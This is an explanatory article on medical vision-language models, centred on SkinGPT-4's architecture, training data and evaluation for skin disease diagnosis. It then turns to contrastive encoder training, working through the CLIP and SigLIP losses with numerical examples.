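# Vision-language models for dermatology and other medical imaging: how they are built and what fine-tuning can and cannot add

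## Vision-language models and the reading of skin images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and either produces text or scores how well an image and a text match. A person can give a text-producing VLM a photograph of a rash and a question, and get a reply in ordinary sentences. Most medical VLMs started out as general-purpose models that researchers then trained further on medical images and text. Dermatology is a good test of this approach because diagnosis usually begins with looking at the skin. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) also notes that the pictures need no special equipment and that health records already contain many of them.

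### One picture, one question

Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a VLM into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. In many designs, that mechanism is a small network called the connecting layer. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which describes an open medical VLM, gives an example of these parts at work, in which a user supplies a close-up of a skin lesion and asks for the most likely condition.

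A computer stores the photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Modern image encoders usually begin by cutting this grid into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, each of which adjusts every list using information from all the others. A list that at first recorded the colour in one corner may eventually also record that this corner lies on the ragged edge of a dark spot. The finished lists are the image's features. Nobody chooses in advance what each number in them represents; the meanings emerge during training.

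The language model cannot use the features directly. It works on tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers, but these lists have their own fixed length and their numbers have different meanings from those in the features. The connecting layer converts the features into lists the language model can use. The simplest version computes *Wv + b*, where *v* is a feature, and the table of numbers *W* and the offset *b* are set by training. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports that the smaller MedGemma turns a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 256 image tokens, and that its language model uses lists of 2,560 numbers. The language model never receives the pixels, so it cannot recover any detail lost by this stage.

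In the usual arrangement, which *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) sets out, the image tokens stand in front of the tokens of the question, and the language model treats the whole as one sequence. It then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, chooses one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. In symbols, each step uses

p(tᵢ | v, q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token tᵢ given the image tokens v, the question q and the answer so far. In Google's example the procedure produced a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, on the ground that a pearly or waxy bump with visible blood vessels is a classic sign of it. A dermatologist had suspected the same. Still, nothing in the formula obliges the answer to lean on v. The probabilities also reflect the wording of the question and everything the model has absorbed about how answers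 to such questions tend to run, and a fluent sentence does not reveal the proportions.

### Training and testing

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on broad data. A language model pretrains by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. An image encoder can pretrain by matching pictures with their captions, as OpenAI's CLIP does in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific dataset. The best-known example in dermatology is older than any of these VLMs. In 2017, Esteva and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 129,450 skin images after it had pretrained on 1.28 million pictures of everyday things in 1,000 categories, according to *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*.

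Builders can train some parts of a model and freeze others, leaving the frozen parts' weights (the numbers that make up the network) unchanged. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes freezing the image encoder and training the language model further. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which builders trained only a layer of 50 million weights connecting an image encoder of 400 million to a language model of 743 billion. The same paper notes that builders of most current VLMs train the encoder and language model together. Freezing saves money and preserves what a part could already do. But a frozen encoder that fails to distinguish two diseases will still fail to do so, however much the rest of the model learns.

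One common test, the zero-shot test, gives the model no labelled examples of the task. *Derm1M* (2025) describes a version for models that score how well an image matches a text. The experimenters turn each candidate disease label into a sentence, such as "This is a dermatological image of melanoma", and take the sentence that best matches the picture. When Google tested MedGemma's encoder, MedSigLIP, this way on 79 skin conditions in 1,612 patients, the encoder reached an average AUC of 0.851. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random picture of a condition above a random picture of something else, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is easier than picking the right disease out of 79, so 0.851 does not mean that the encoder did that in 85% of cases. The term "zero-shot" is also a loose fit here, because Google had already trained the encoder on some 51,000 labelled skin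 images.

A linear probe tests what information the encoder's features hold. The experimenter freezes the encoder, collects its features for a set of labelled pictures and fits a simple classifier to them. On the same 79 conditions, the probe scored 0.881, a modest gain over zero-shot. Because the probe bypasses the language model, it can show whether a wrong answer from the full VLM began in the encoder or later.

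Visual question answering (VQA) tests the whole chain from picture and question to answer. Google's skin test uses one picture from each of 1,996 patients and offers four diagnoses, three of them drawn at random from the other conditions in the set. Guessing gets a quarter right, and a random wrong option may look nothing like the disease in the picture. *DermoGPT* (Ru, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes its wrong options from related or look-alike diseases, which makes the question much harder in the same format. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without the list of options.

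### What a dermatologist works from

Dermatologists use more than a skin lesion's appearance to make a diagnosis. *E‐SSSential questions and 3‐D mnemonic to diagnose dermatologic diseases*, a short teaching article, divides diagnosis into steps: establish the findings, search for diseases that could explain them, and then confirm or rule out the candidates through the patient's history, technical examinations or a biopsy. The list of candidates, called the differential diagnosis, might include eczema, psoriasis, a fungal infection and an early skin cancer for a scaly red patch on the shin. These look alike but need different treatments. According to the article, doctors often skip the second step and then order broad, untargeted tests. Some evaluations of VLMs also ask for a differential. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*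 (2026) has each model return up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood.

The two main kinds of skin image are clinical photographs, taken with an ordinary camera, and dermoscopic images, taken through a lit magnifier called a dermoscope. The dermoscope reduces reflection from the outermost layer of skin. This reveals pigment networks and blood vessel patterns that the naked eye cannot see, as *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* explains. General practices often lack a dermoscope, and patients rarely have one.

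A camera cannot record the patient's history or how the lesion feels. The history covers how long the lesion has been there, whether it itches or bleeds, and what the patient has already put on it. The doctor touches a lump to learn whether it is firm or rough and how deep it goes. Salava (2026), in *The important role of palpation in the examination of solitary skin lesions*, argues that nobody can learn this skill from pictures. If doubt remains, the doctor takes a biopsy and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. This examination, called histopathology, is the usual reference standard for skin cancer but is less usual for harmless lesions, which few doctors would remove just to complete a dataset. A 2018 review of skin cancer diagnosis, summarised in *From the Cochrane Library*, required tissue proof for every cancer but accepted follow-up for some benign lesions. In Google's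 four-option test, dermatologists determined the correct answers from images and patient information, so a model's score there measures agreement with other readers of pictures.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader, human or machine, flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a meta-analysis of 100 studies of melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, in which experienced dermatologists with dermoscopy reached a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3%. Primary care physicians reached 49.5% and 91.3%. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 suspicious spots were melanomas, the dermatologists would catch about 43 of them and raise about 178 false alarms, while the primary care physicians would catch about 25 and raise about 83. The gap is approximate because the studies differed in their cases.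 Either measure alone is easy to inflate, since a reader who called every spot a melanoma would have perfect sensitivity. A fair comparison therefore fixes one measure and compares the other. In the Cochrane review, at a fixed specificity of 80%, adding dermoscopy to plain inspection raised the predicted sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma from 79% to 93%.

Skin colour affects all of this. It matters for diagnosis because the early signs of some diseases stand out less on dark skin, as Zhou, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *Pre-trained multimodal large language model enhances dermatological diagnosis using SkinGPT-4*. Researchers usually record skin colour as the Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale of how skin reacts to sun, from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which almost never does. Types V and VI are the darkest. The scale is only a rough measure of tone, because it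 grades burning and tanning and often relies on self-reports.

### Choosing from a list and writing an answer

Before VLMs, a program for reading skin images was nearly always a classifier, which takes a picture and returns a probability for each entry on a list fixed before training. Esteva's network had one list of three broad groups and another of nine disease classes, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* gives its accuracy as 72.1% on the first and 55.4% on the second. If a patient has a disease outside the list, the classifier still divides its probabilities among the listed entries. A VLM that generates text has no such list, so it can name any disease its vocabulary can express, add that the picture is too blurred, or answer a different question.

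Builders had several reasons for wanting this. Zhou and colleagues complained that patients could not talk to classifiers, which also left a dermatologist to write the report and make the decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, stress that in medicine a correct label is not enough, and that a doctor should be able to check that it rests on clinical evidence. Dermatology covers hundreds of conditions, many of them rare, and Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DermFM-Zero*, argue that collecting a labelled dataset and retraining a model for each new clinical question cannot keep up. Text input also lets users include a patient's age and symptoms in the prompt with the photograph.

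Despite these gains, a model that answers in sentences gives a hospital no threshold to adjust. With a classifier's probabilities, the hospital can lower the threshold for "melanoma", which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Google acknowledges in its MedGemma report that asking a text-generating model to classify may do worse than fitting a classifier to its encoder's features. Free text is also hard to score. The benchmark on patients' own photographs counts a diagnosis as wrong if the experimenters cannot map it to a category in their dataset, which will penalise some reasonable answers.

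The explanations deserve the most caution because the model generates them token by token, just as it does the diagnosis, so a plausible explanation is not independent evidence that the diagnosis is right. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes the general point that fluency should not be mistaken for clinical reliability. Ru and colleagues try to tie the explanation to the diagnosis by training DermoGPT to describe the lesion first, reason from that description and only then name a disease, much as a dermatologist would. Dialogue also has limits. A doctor asks the patient further questions, whereas SkinGPT-4, according to its developers, relies on what the user chooses to provide.

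Match-scoring VLMs such as CLIP choose from a list, as a classifier does, but anyone can change the list by typing a new one.

In 2017, Esteva's classifier matched 21 dermatologists at recognising cancers, but *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* objects that no data were released with which others could check the result. SkinGPT-4, published as a preprint in 2023 and a journal article in 2024, joined an image encoder to Meta's language model Llama 2 so that users could discuss a skin photograph with it. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced PanDerm, an image model for dermatology, in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*. The same year brought Derm1M, a collection of 1,029,761 image-text pairs; DermLIP, a family of models trained on it to score how well images and text match; and MedGemma. DermoGPT and DermFM-Zero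 followed in early 2026, the latter trained on over 4 million skin images and image-text pairs.

The models among these that write answers were all built from general ones: SkinGPT-4 from Llama 2, MedGemma from Google's Gemma 3, and DermoGPT from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Each base model could already handle language and had been trained on a good deal of medical text before its medical fine-tuning began. The fine-tuning added little compared with what the base model had already learned, which raises the question of how much expertise further training can add to a general model.

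## How SkinGPT-4 is built, trained and tested

SkinGPT-4 is a good first example of what fine-tuning can and cannot add, because its developers trained only one small layer and took every other part, unchanged, from general-purpose models. Despite its name, it contains nothing from OpenAI's GPT-4. Its name and design follow MiniGPT-4, an open-source vision-language model from 2023.

MiniGPT-4 takes an image encoder and a network called the Q-Former from an earlier system, BLIP-2, and connects them through a single linear layer to Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA (*MiniGPT-4*, 2023). Its developers trained it first on a large collection of captioned pictures and then on a smaller, cleaner set in the form of conversations. Training took around ten hours on four A100 graphics processors because only the linear layer had to change, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*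 (2024). *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) reports that a variant with three linear layers performed worst.

For the version published in *Nature Communications* in July 2024, Zhou and colleagues replaced Vicuna with Llama-2-13b-chat, Meta's 13-billion-weight chat model, and trained the linear layer on pictures of skin disease.

### From photograph to prompt

Every photograph enters SkinGPT-4 as a square of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The encoder, a vision transformer, uses patches 14 pixels on a side, which gives 224² / 14² = 256 patches of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers each. It multiplies each patch by a table *E* to produce a list of 1,408 numbers:

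z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; …; x₂₅₆E] + E_pos

Here xᵢ is the *i*-th patch. The extra entry x_class starts out the same for every picture and serves to collect information about the picture as a whole. E_pos adds a pattern that depends on each patch's position, without which the encoder could not distinguish a photograph from the same photograph with its patches shuffled. The result is 257 lists, which then pass through 39 layers. Each layer performs two operations:

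z′ₗ = MSA(LN(zₗ₋₁)) + zₗ₋₁

zₗ = MLP(LN(z′ₗ)) + z′ₗ

LN rescales the numbers. MSA (multi-head self-attention) exchanges information between patches through 16 parallel channels, and MLP then processes each list separately. The terms after the plus signs carry the previous values forward, so each layer adjusts the lists instead of rebuilding them. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) identifies this general-purpose encoder, which MiniGPT-4 also uses, as a ViT-G/14 from the EVA-CLIP family.

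The Q-Former condenses the 257 lists into 32. It contains 32 lists of its own, called queries, each 768 numbers long, as *BLIP-2* (2023) specifies. Training fixed their starting values, so they begin the same for every picture. In every other layer the queries take in image features by cross-attention, which in simplified form gives query *i* a weighted average:

rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V fⱼ

where fⱼ is the *j*-th feature list and *V* is a trained table. The weights aᵢⱼ are positive, sum to 1, and are larger where query and feature match. One query might draw mostly on the texture in the middle of the picture and another on the background. The output is 32 × 768 = 24,576 numbers, about a fifteenth of the 361,856 that the encoder produced.

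BLIP-2's developers wanted this bottleneck because it makes the queries keep the visual information most relevant to the accompanying text. The choice of text therefore matters a lot for a medical model. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) identifies the source as LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, and lists the three training tasks of matching pictures with captions, judging whether a given pair belongs together, and writing captions. A web caption may mention a woman's face but will rarely mention the ragged border of a spot on it, so this training did little to make the queries preserve such borders. Vo presents BLIP-2 as a template in which the two large parts stay frozen and the Q-Former between them learns, whereas SkinGPT-4 freezes the Q-Former as well.

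The linear layer, which the SkinGPT-4 article calls the alignment layer, turns each Q-Former output qᵢ into Wqᵢ + b, a list of 5,120 numbers, which is the length Llama-2-13b-chat uses for its tokens. The 32 new lists then go into a fixed prompt, which consists of a heading that marks an instruction, the image lists between a pair of markers, the question "Could you describe the skin disease in this image for me?", and a heading that marks the start of the response. The question implies that the image shows a disease, which is a poor default for a user who has photographed healthy skin.

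### A mole in a single patch

Before any network runs, software reduces the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes detail. For a photograph from a 12-megapixel phone camera, this discards more than 99% of the pixels. If a patient's photograph of a forearm covers a field 10 cm across, each pixel in the reduced image covers about 0.45 mm and each patch covers 6.25 mm, enough to contain a small mole. The patch's 196 pixels can show the mole's general colour and rough outline, but not fine hairs or thin blood vessels.

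In a close-up of a 2 cm field, a patch covers 1.25 mm and the same mole spreads over about 25 patches. Zhou and colleagues added a guide that prompts users to take suitable pictures, which makes sense given these numbers. But a close-up leaves out the surrounding skin, which a doctor would want to see to compare one mole with its neighbours or to check how far a rash extends. A larger input preserves more detail in a wider picture. At the 896 by 896 pixels that MedGemma accepts, 14 pixels of the 10 cm picture would cover about 1.6 mm.

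SkinGPT-4 may also have inherited MiniGPT-4's weakness in locating objects. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* notes that MiniGPT-4 failed to identify where the windows were in a picture, and suggests that too little of its training text described positions. The first set of skin labels used to train SkinGPT-4 would not have corrected this, because it records what a lesion looks like but not where it is on the body.

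### The trainable part

The table *W* has 768 × 5,120 = 3,932,160 entries and the offset *b* has 5,120, so the linear layer has 3,937,280 weights. Training changed only these weights. Llama alone has about 3,300 times as many.

The image encoder and the language model learned no dermatology from this training. The encoder computes the same features from a picture of a melanoma as it did before, and what Llama generates about treating eczema comes from its general pretraining. The layer between them learned to turn the features that tend to accompany psoriasis, for example, into lists of numbers that make Llama likely to produce the word "psoriasis". The layer resembles a linear probe, except that its output goes to a chatbot instead of a fixed list of labels.

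Training the layer can magnify a small difference between the Q-Former's outputs for a melanoma and a harmless mole, but it cannot create a difference where none exists. The layer also processes each of the 32 outputs separately, so any weighing of one visual clue against another after the Q-Former has to happen in Llama, whose weights were never updated on skin images. *mBLIP* (2023) similarly notes that BLIP-2's frozen language model cannot adapt to the peculiarities of a task such as VQA.

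Translating image features into language better may still help a lot. MiniGPT-4 and SkinGPT-4 have the same encoder and the same Q-Former, so wherever SkinGPT-4 interprets an image better, the information was already in the features and MiniGPT-4 failed to use it. This design cannot show how much more a medically trained encoder would add.

Zhou and colleagues report that training took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, even though it updated so few weights. The error signal has to pass back through all of Llama's layers to reach the linear layer, so the whole language model must stay in memory during training.

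### Two rounds of training

MiniGPT-4's training, as *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* describes it, uses the linear layer's output as a "soft prompt", a set of inputs that steers the frozen language model towards the correct text. In the notation of the previous section, the usual way to do this is to minimise

L = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | v, q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where the tᵢ are the tokens of the text that belongs to the picture. The loss falls as the model gives that text a higher probability. SkinGPT-4 went through two rounds of such training, with different text in each.

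The first round of training used SKINCON, 3,886 pictures that dermatologists had labelled for 48 visual signs. Of these, 3,230 come from the Fitzpatrick 17k collection and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images. Dermatologists use these signs to describe skin, such as erythema (redness), plaque (a broad raised area), papule (a small bump), scale, crust and ulcer. The aim was for SkinGPT-4 to describe a lesion in these terms before trying to name the disease.

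SKINCON's coverage of its 48 signs is very uneven. Erythema (redness) appears in 2,139 pictures and plaque in 1,966, each more than half of the set, but only 22 signs appear in 50 pictures or more. The set has 21 examples of a wheal, the typical swelling of hives, and five of a burrow, the short track that a scabies mite leaves in the skin. A model trained on these labels has almost no chance to learn what a burrow looks like. The best-represented signs, erythema and plaque, are also among the least useful for telling one disease from another, because they occur in so many skin diseases.

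The second round used 49,043 pictures paired with diagnoses or doctors' descriptions. Of these, 18,856 came from DermNet, a public collection, and 30,187 from the team's own hospital material. The pictures fall into 15 classes and a small remainder. The largest class, "Melanoma skin cancer, nevi, moles", holds 23,373 pictures, or 48% of the total. It combines melanoma with nevi, or moles, which are mostly harmless but are the growths doctors most need to distinguish from melanoma. The article does not give the number of melanomas. Another class of 8,166 pictures combines basal cell carcinoma with actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that is not yet a cancer.

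The pooling may matter less for training than for judging the results, because SkinGPT-4 learned from text rather than class numbers, and the text could be more specific than the class. The developers' illustrations, for example, label individual pictures "basal cell carcinoma" and "actinic keratosis". But readers cannot tell from the published table whether SkinGPT-4 was trained on enough melanomas to recognise one. Hives, the smallest named class, has 212 pictures, and bacterial infections has 228. The largest class is about 110 times the size of the hives class.

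According to the article, each training round lasts at most 20 epochs of 5,000 updates, where an epoch is a block of updates rather than one pass through the data. An earlier version of SkinGPT-4 used two pictures per update. At that rate, a full round would go through the SKINCON pictures about 51 times and the larger set about four times. The developers capped the text at 160 tokens, roughly a short paragraph.

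### Two photographs as an ablation study

An ablation study removes one part of a system at a time to find out what each contributes. Zhou and colleagues gave one model only the first round of training and another only the second, and compared both with the full SkinGPT-4 and with MiniGPT-4. The published evidence consists of the models' answers to two photographs, one of actinic keratosis on an elderly woman's face and one of eczema on the fingertips. The answers appear at length in a September 2023 preprint. Zhou and colleagues did not score these models on a test set.

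| Model | Actinic keratosis | Fingertip eczema |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Acne | Cracked or flaking skin, from dry weather and hand washing |
| First round only | Viral warts | Psoriasis |
| Second round only | Epidermal cyst | Eczema |
| Both rounds | Actinic keratosis | Eczema |

The developers conclude that both rounds are necessary. But the second round alone was enough for the right diagnosis on the eczema picture, so only one photograph supports the claim that the SKINCON round improves diagnosis. One success where another model failed could easily be luck, particularly since SkinGPT-4 can give different answers to the same picture.

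The wording of the answers is more informative than the diagnoses. The model given only the first round of training listed plaque, crust, erythema and a central dent for the actinic keratosis, which the developers consider accurate. It then attributed the lesion to a papillomavirus, citing the patient's history of similar warts elsewhere on the body, although no one had supplied a history. A language model trained on many case reports tends to continue its text the way a case report would, and training a layer in front of it does not prevent this.

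The full model's answer has problems too. Zhou and colleagues credit it with identifying "plaque, nodules, pustules, and scarring" in the picture. The printed answer uses these words in a general account of the disease, in which there "may be" pustules and the lesions "can" lead to scarring. A language model could write such an account from the name of the disease alone, so it is poor evidence that SkinGPT-4 detected any of these signs. When asked about causes, the model then described actinic keratosis as another name for squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer that can spread to the lymph nodes, lungs and liver. This is wrong, and a patient who read it would believe they had cancer even though the model's diagnosis was right. In the same illustration, the dermatologist correctly replies that some untreated spots may progress to squamous cell carcinoma.

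The dermatologists in these examples also worked differently. For the picture of fingertips, the dermatologist first asked whether both palms were affected, then suggested a possible infection and warned that local symptoms may not be enough for a diagnosis. The developers count SkinGPT-4's "eczema" as verified by dermatologists, so at least two specialists seem to have favored different diagnoses for the same picture.

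### The 150 cases

For the main evaluation, Zhou and colleagues assembled 150 real cases, ten from each of the 15 classes. For each case, they asked SkinGPT-4 to describe the disease, list additional features, explain the cause and recommend treatment. Five board-certified dermatologists answered the same four questions from the pictures. They then read SkinGPT-4's answers, knowing that a language model had written them, and rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

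In SkinGPT-4's main result, dermatologists agreed in 80.63% of ratings that the diagnosis was "correct or relevant", and agreed strongly in 75.00%. The 80.63% measures agreement, though later papers sometimes cite it as an accuracy of 80%. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the model's answer with a correct one fixed in advance. Here the dermatologist read the model's answer first and then judged whether it was acceptable. People find it easier to accept a plausible diagnosis than to arrive at the same one independently, and the word "relevant" makes agreement easier still. If a picture shows an early melanoma and the model describes an unusual mole, a rater could reasonably call that relevant even though the model missed a cancer.

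The ratings of the other statements suggest that general goodwill played some part. While 80.63% of the ratings agreed that the diagnosis was correct or relevant, 87.50% agreed that SkinGPT-4 can help doctors with diagnosis. If both figures have the same denominator, at least 6.87% of the ratings were from people who thought SkinGPT-4 can help with diagnosis but didn't agree that its diagnosis was correct or relevant. Agreement was highest, at 92.50%, for the statement that SkinGPT-4 protects patients' privacy if it can run locally, which is nearly true by definition and doesn't depend on the 150 cases. Willingness to use SkinGPT-4 was lowest, at 77.50%.

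It is also unclear what the team counted. A score of 75.00% would mean 112.5 of the 150 cases, or 562.5 of 750 ratings if all five dermatologists rated every case, and neither count can be a fraction. A total of 160 would fit, with 120 strong agreements and nine ordinary ones, but the article's main text gives no such total, and other totals might produce similar percentages. Without the total, readers can't calculate a proper margin of error, but for 150 independent judgements it would be about six percentage points either way.

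Testing ten cases per class is a sensible way to cover many diseases, but it cannot establish safety for any of them. Even if all ten cases in the pooled class had been melanomas and SkinGPT-4 had named every one, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 69%. Because each class has the same number of cases, the average also does not describe results in any real clinic, where some of these classes are far more common than others.

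The article reports no score on the 150 cases for MiniGPT-4, either of the one-round models, or an ordinary classifier. Any of these would have helped to show what the medical training contributed. The five dermatologists made their own diagnoses, but the article does not report how often these matched one another or a biopsy, so there is no human figure to compare with the 80.63%. The team also did not rate Llama's answers with the picture removed, which would have shown how many "informative" explanations need no picture. The preprint's contribution statement lists nine authors, two of them from a hospital dermatology department, as having conducted the clinical evaluation, but does not specify whether any of them were among the raters.

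A second test measured consistency. The team ran SkinGPT-4 ten times on each of 45 pictures and obtained a "consistency ratio" of 93.73%. (They report taking five pictures from each class, but five from each of 15 classes would be 75.) Consistency matters because a patient who uploads the same photograph twice should not get two diagnoses, but it is weak evidence of correctness, since a model that always answered "eczema" would score 100%. The developers report that where the answers varied, dermatologists could see features of more than one condition in the pictures. Their example is a benign tumour easily confused with melanoma. If that pattern is general, disagreement between runs could be used to flag cases that need a doctor. Zhou and colleagues propose something similar, generating several diagnoses and taking a vote, but a vote would hide the disagreement unless the model also reported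 it.

They also compared speed, on 20 responses each. SkinGPT-4 replied within seconds and online dermatologists took minutes, a result that needed no statistical test.

### A test by a rival team

Oruganty, Murali and colleagues (2025) provide some of the missing measurements in *DermETAS-SNA LLM*. They retrained SkinGPT-4 on SKINCON and DermNet and tested it on DermNet's original 23 disease categories. It named the right category for 52.92% of pictures, compared with about 4% for uniform random guessing. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false labels, was 48.51%. If the team froze the same parts as the original developers, these results are decent evidence that features from a general-purpose encoder carry information about skin disease, though far from enough for diagnosis.

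This result may understate or overstate SkinGPT-4's performance. Oruganty and colleagues were presenting a competing system, which scored 59.89%, and they did not have the original team's hospital pictures, which made up 62% of the second round. Their SkinGPT-4 therefore had weaker training data than the published one. They also mention duplicate images in DermNet, which inflate a score when copies of one picture are in both the training and the test data.

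The same team asked eight licensed doctors to rate answers about seven common conditions, using statements almost identical to those of Zhou and colleagues. Only 48.2% of the ratings for SkinGPT-4 were favourable, against about 80% in the original study, and 37.8% were "strongly disagree". The doctors also rated answers to the same questions from other systems that could draw on passages from dermatology textbooks, so SkinGPT-4 may have looked worse by comparison. The questions also covered side effects, prognosis and follow-up care, which its training had emphasised much less. Agreement ratings depend heavily on who the raters are, which questions they ask and what else they have just read, so the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, and neither transfers to a new setting.

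### The developers' own limits, and three language models

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limits of SkinGPT-4. Patients' pictures vary in camera, angle and lighting, and the model performed acceptably despite such variation on a set of acne photographs they show. However, they had no data to train it to grade disease severity, and no pictures of patients with several skin diseases at once, which is common in practice. They warn that invented medical facts could be fatal, and a notice they placed on the software's page tells users to consult a physician. Their training pictures came mostly from people with Fitzpatrick skin types I to IV, and they expect worse results on darker skin. A conference poster, *SkinGPT-4 provides a generalizable foundation for fair and customizable skin disease classification* (2025), mentions preliminary tests that found differences by skin tone.

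These warnings fit awkwardly with the article's description of SkinGPT-4 as an on-call family doctor that helps users to diagnose themselves.

The developers also expect more advanced language models to improve the diagnoses. Their own publications give some reason to doubt this, because they tested three different language models with the same training pictures and the same design for the 150-case evaluation. The first preprint, *SkinGPT-4* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2023), used MiniGPT-4 with its original language model, Vicuna. The September preprint used Falcon-40B-Instruct, which has 40 billion weights, and the journal article used Llama-2-13b-chat.

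| Language model | Reported training | Diagnosis "correct or relevant" |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 9 hours on two V100 processors | 78.76% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 24 hours on eight A100 processors | 80.00% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 24 hours on eight A100 processors | 80.63% |

The ratings differ by less than two percentage points across the whole range, and Falcon, with three times as many weights as Llama, was rated slightly lower. There were practical reasons to change models. Vicuna's licence ruled out commercial use, and Falcon needed an 80 GB processor even in compressed form, whereas the Llama version runs on a machine with 30 GB of memory. The similar ratings are weak evidence that the main constraint lies earlier in the chain, in the frozen encoder and Q-Former, which deliver the same 32 lists to whichever language model comes next. The evidence is weak because such a coarse measure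 could hide a real improvement.

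## Image encoders trained on medical pictures

SkinGPT-4's developers left its image encoder unchanged. Other teams train the encoder on medical pictures. Training needs feedback, and few skin pictures come with a confirmed diagnosis, so most teams take the feedback from text that already accompanies a picture or from the picture itself.

### Matching pictures with captions

Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, works on batches of N pictures with their captions. The image encoder condenses each picture into a single list of numbers uᵢ, and a text encoder turns each caption into a list vⱼ of the same length. Software scales every list to length 1, multiplies the entries in matching positions and adds up the products:

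sᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ

This gives an N × N table of similarities between −1 and 1, one for each combination of picture and caption, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities on the diagonal and lower the rest.

Suppose a batch consists of a melanoma, a harmless mole and a patch of psoriasis, and the half-trained encoders produce these similarities:

| | "Melanoma" | "Mole" | "Psoriasis" |
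|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the melanoma | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the mole | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the psoriasis | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

CLIP's loss turns each row into a multiple-choice question about which caption belongs to the picture, and each column into one about which picture belongs to the caption:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log pᵢ + log p′ᵢ]

pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

p′ᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ)

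The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. With τ = 0.1, the melanoma's row becomes e⁵, e⁴ and e¹, or 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7. The correct caption gets a probability of 148.4/205.7 = 0.72, so the row's loss is −log 0.72 = 0.33. The mole's row has the same loss, and the psoriasis row has a loss of only 0.01. The table is symmetric, so the columns give the same losses as the rows, and the average is L = 0.22. The melanoma and the mole account for 98% of it, so the next update will mostly push those two apart.

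That pressure exists only when the melanoma and the mole are in the same batch. If an unrelated rash with similarities of 0.1 replaced the mole, the loss for the melanoma's row would drop from 0.33 to 0.04. The captions also have to differ. If both read "pigmented lesion on the back", the loss doesn't push the encoder to record what separates a cancer from a mole.

SigLIP, a later method from Google, asks a separate yes-or-no question about each cell:

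L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(zᵢⱼ(t sᵢⱼ + b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and *t* and *b* are learned during training. With t = 10 and b = −4, the melanoma photo matches its own caption with probability σ(1) = 0.73, the mole's caption with σ(0) = 0.50 and the psoriasis caption with σ(−3) = 0.05. The losses for these three cells are 0.31, 0.69 and 0.05, and the loss for the whole table is L = 0.78. The two methods' losses are on different scales, so 0.78 cannot be compared with 0.22. Each cell's loss can be computed without summing over its row, which makes it easier to divide a large batch among processors.

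Both losses treat every wrong pairing as equally wrong. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SkinCLIP-VL*, point out this weakness of contrastive training for ambiguous skin lesions. If a batch includes two psoriasis patients, each patient's caption is also true of the other's picture, but training pushes that caption and picture apart. This must happen often, even in small batches. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) lists 32 pairs per processor for its CLIP and SigLIP models. If 32 pairs were drawn at random from 390 equally common diseases, at least two would share a disease about 73% of the time. Real diseases are far from equally common, which makes a match more likely.

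### Training without captions

Self-supervised training needs no captions or labels because the network learns by filling in hidden parts of each picture. Yan and colleagues trained PanDerm this way on 2,149,706 pictures. About 35% were small crops from whole-body photography, 25% microscope images of tissue, 21% clinical photographs and 18% dermoscopic images.

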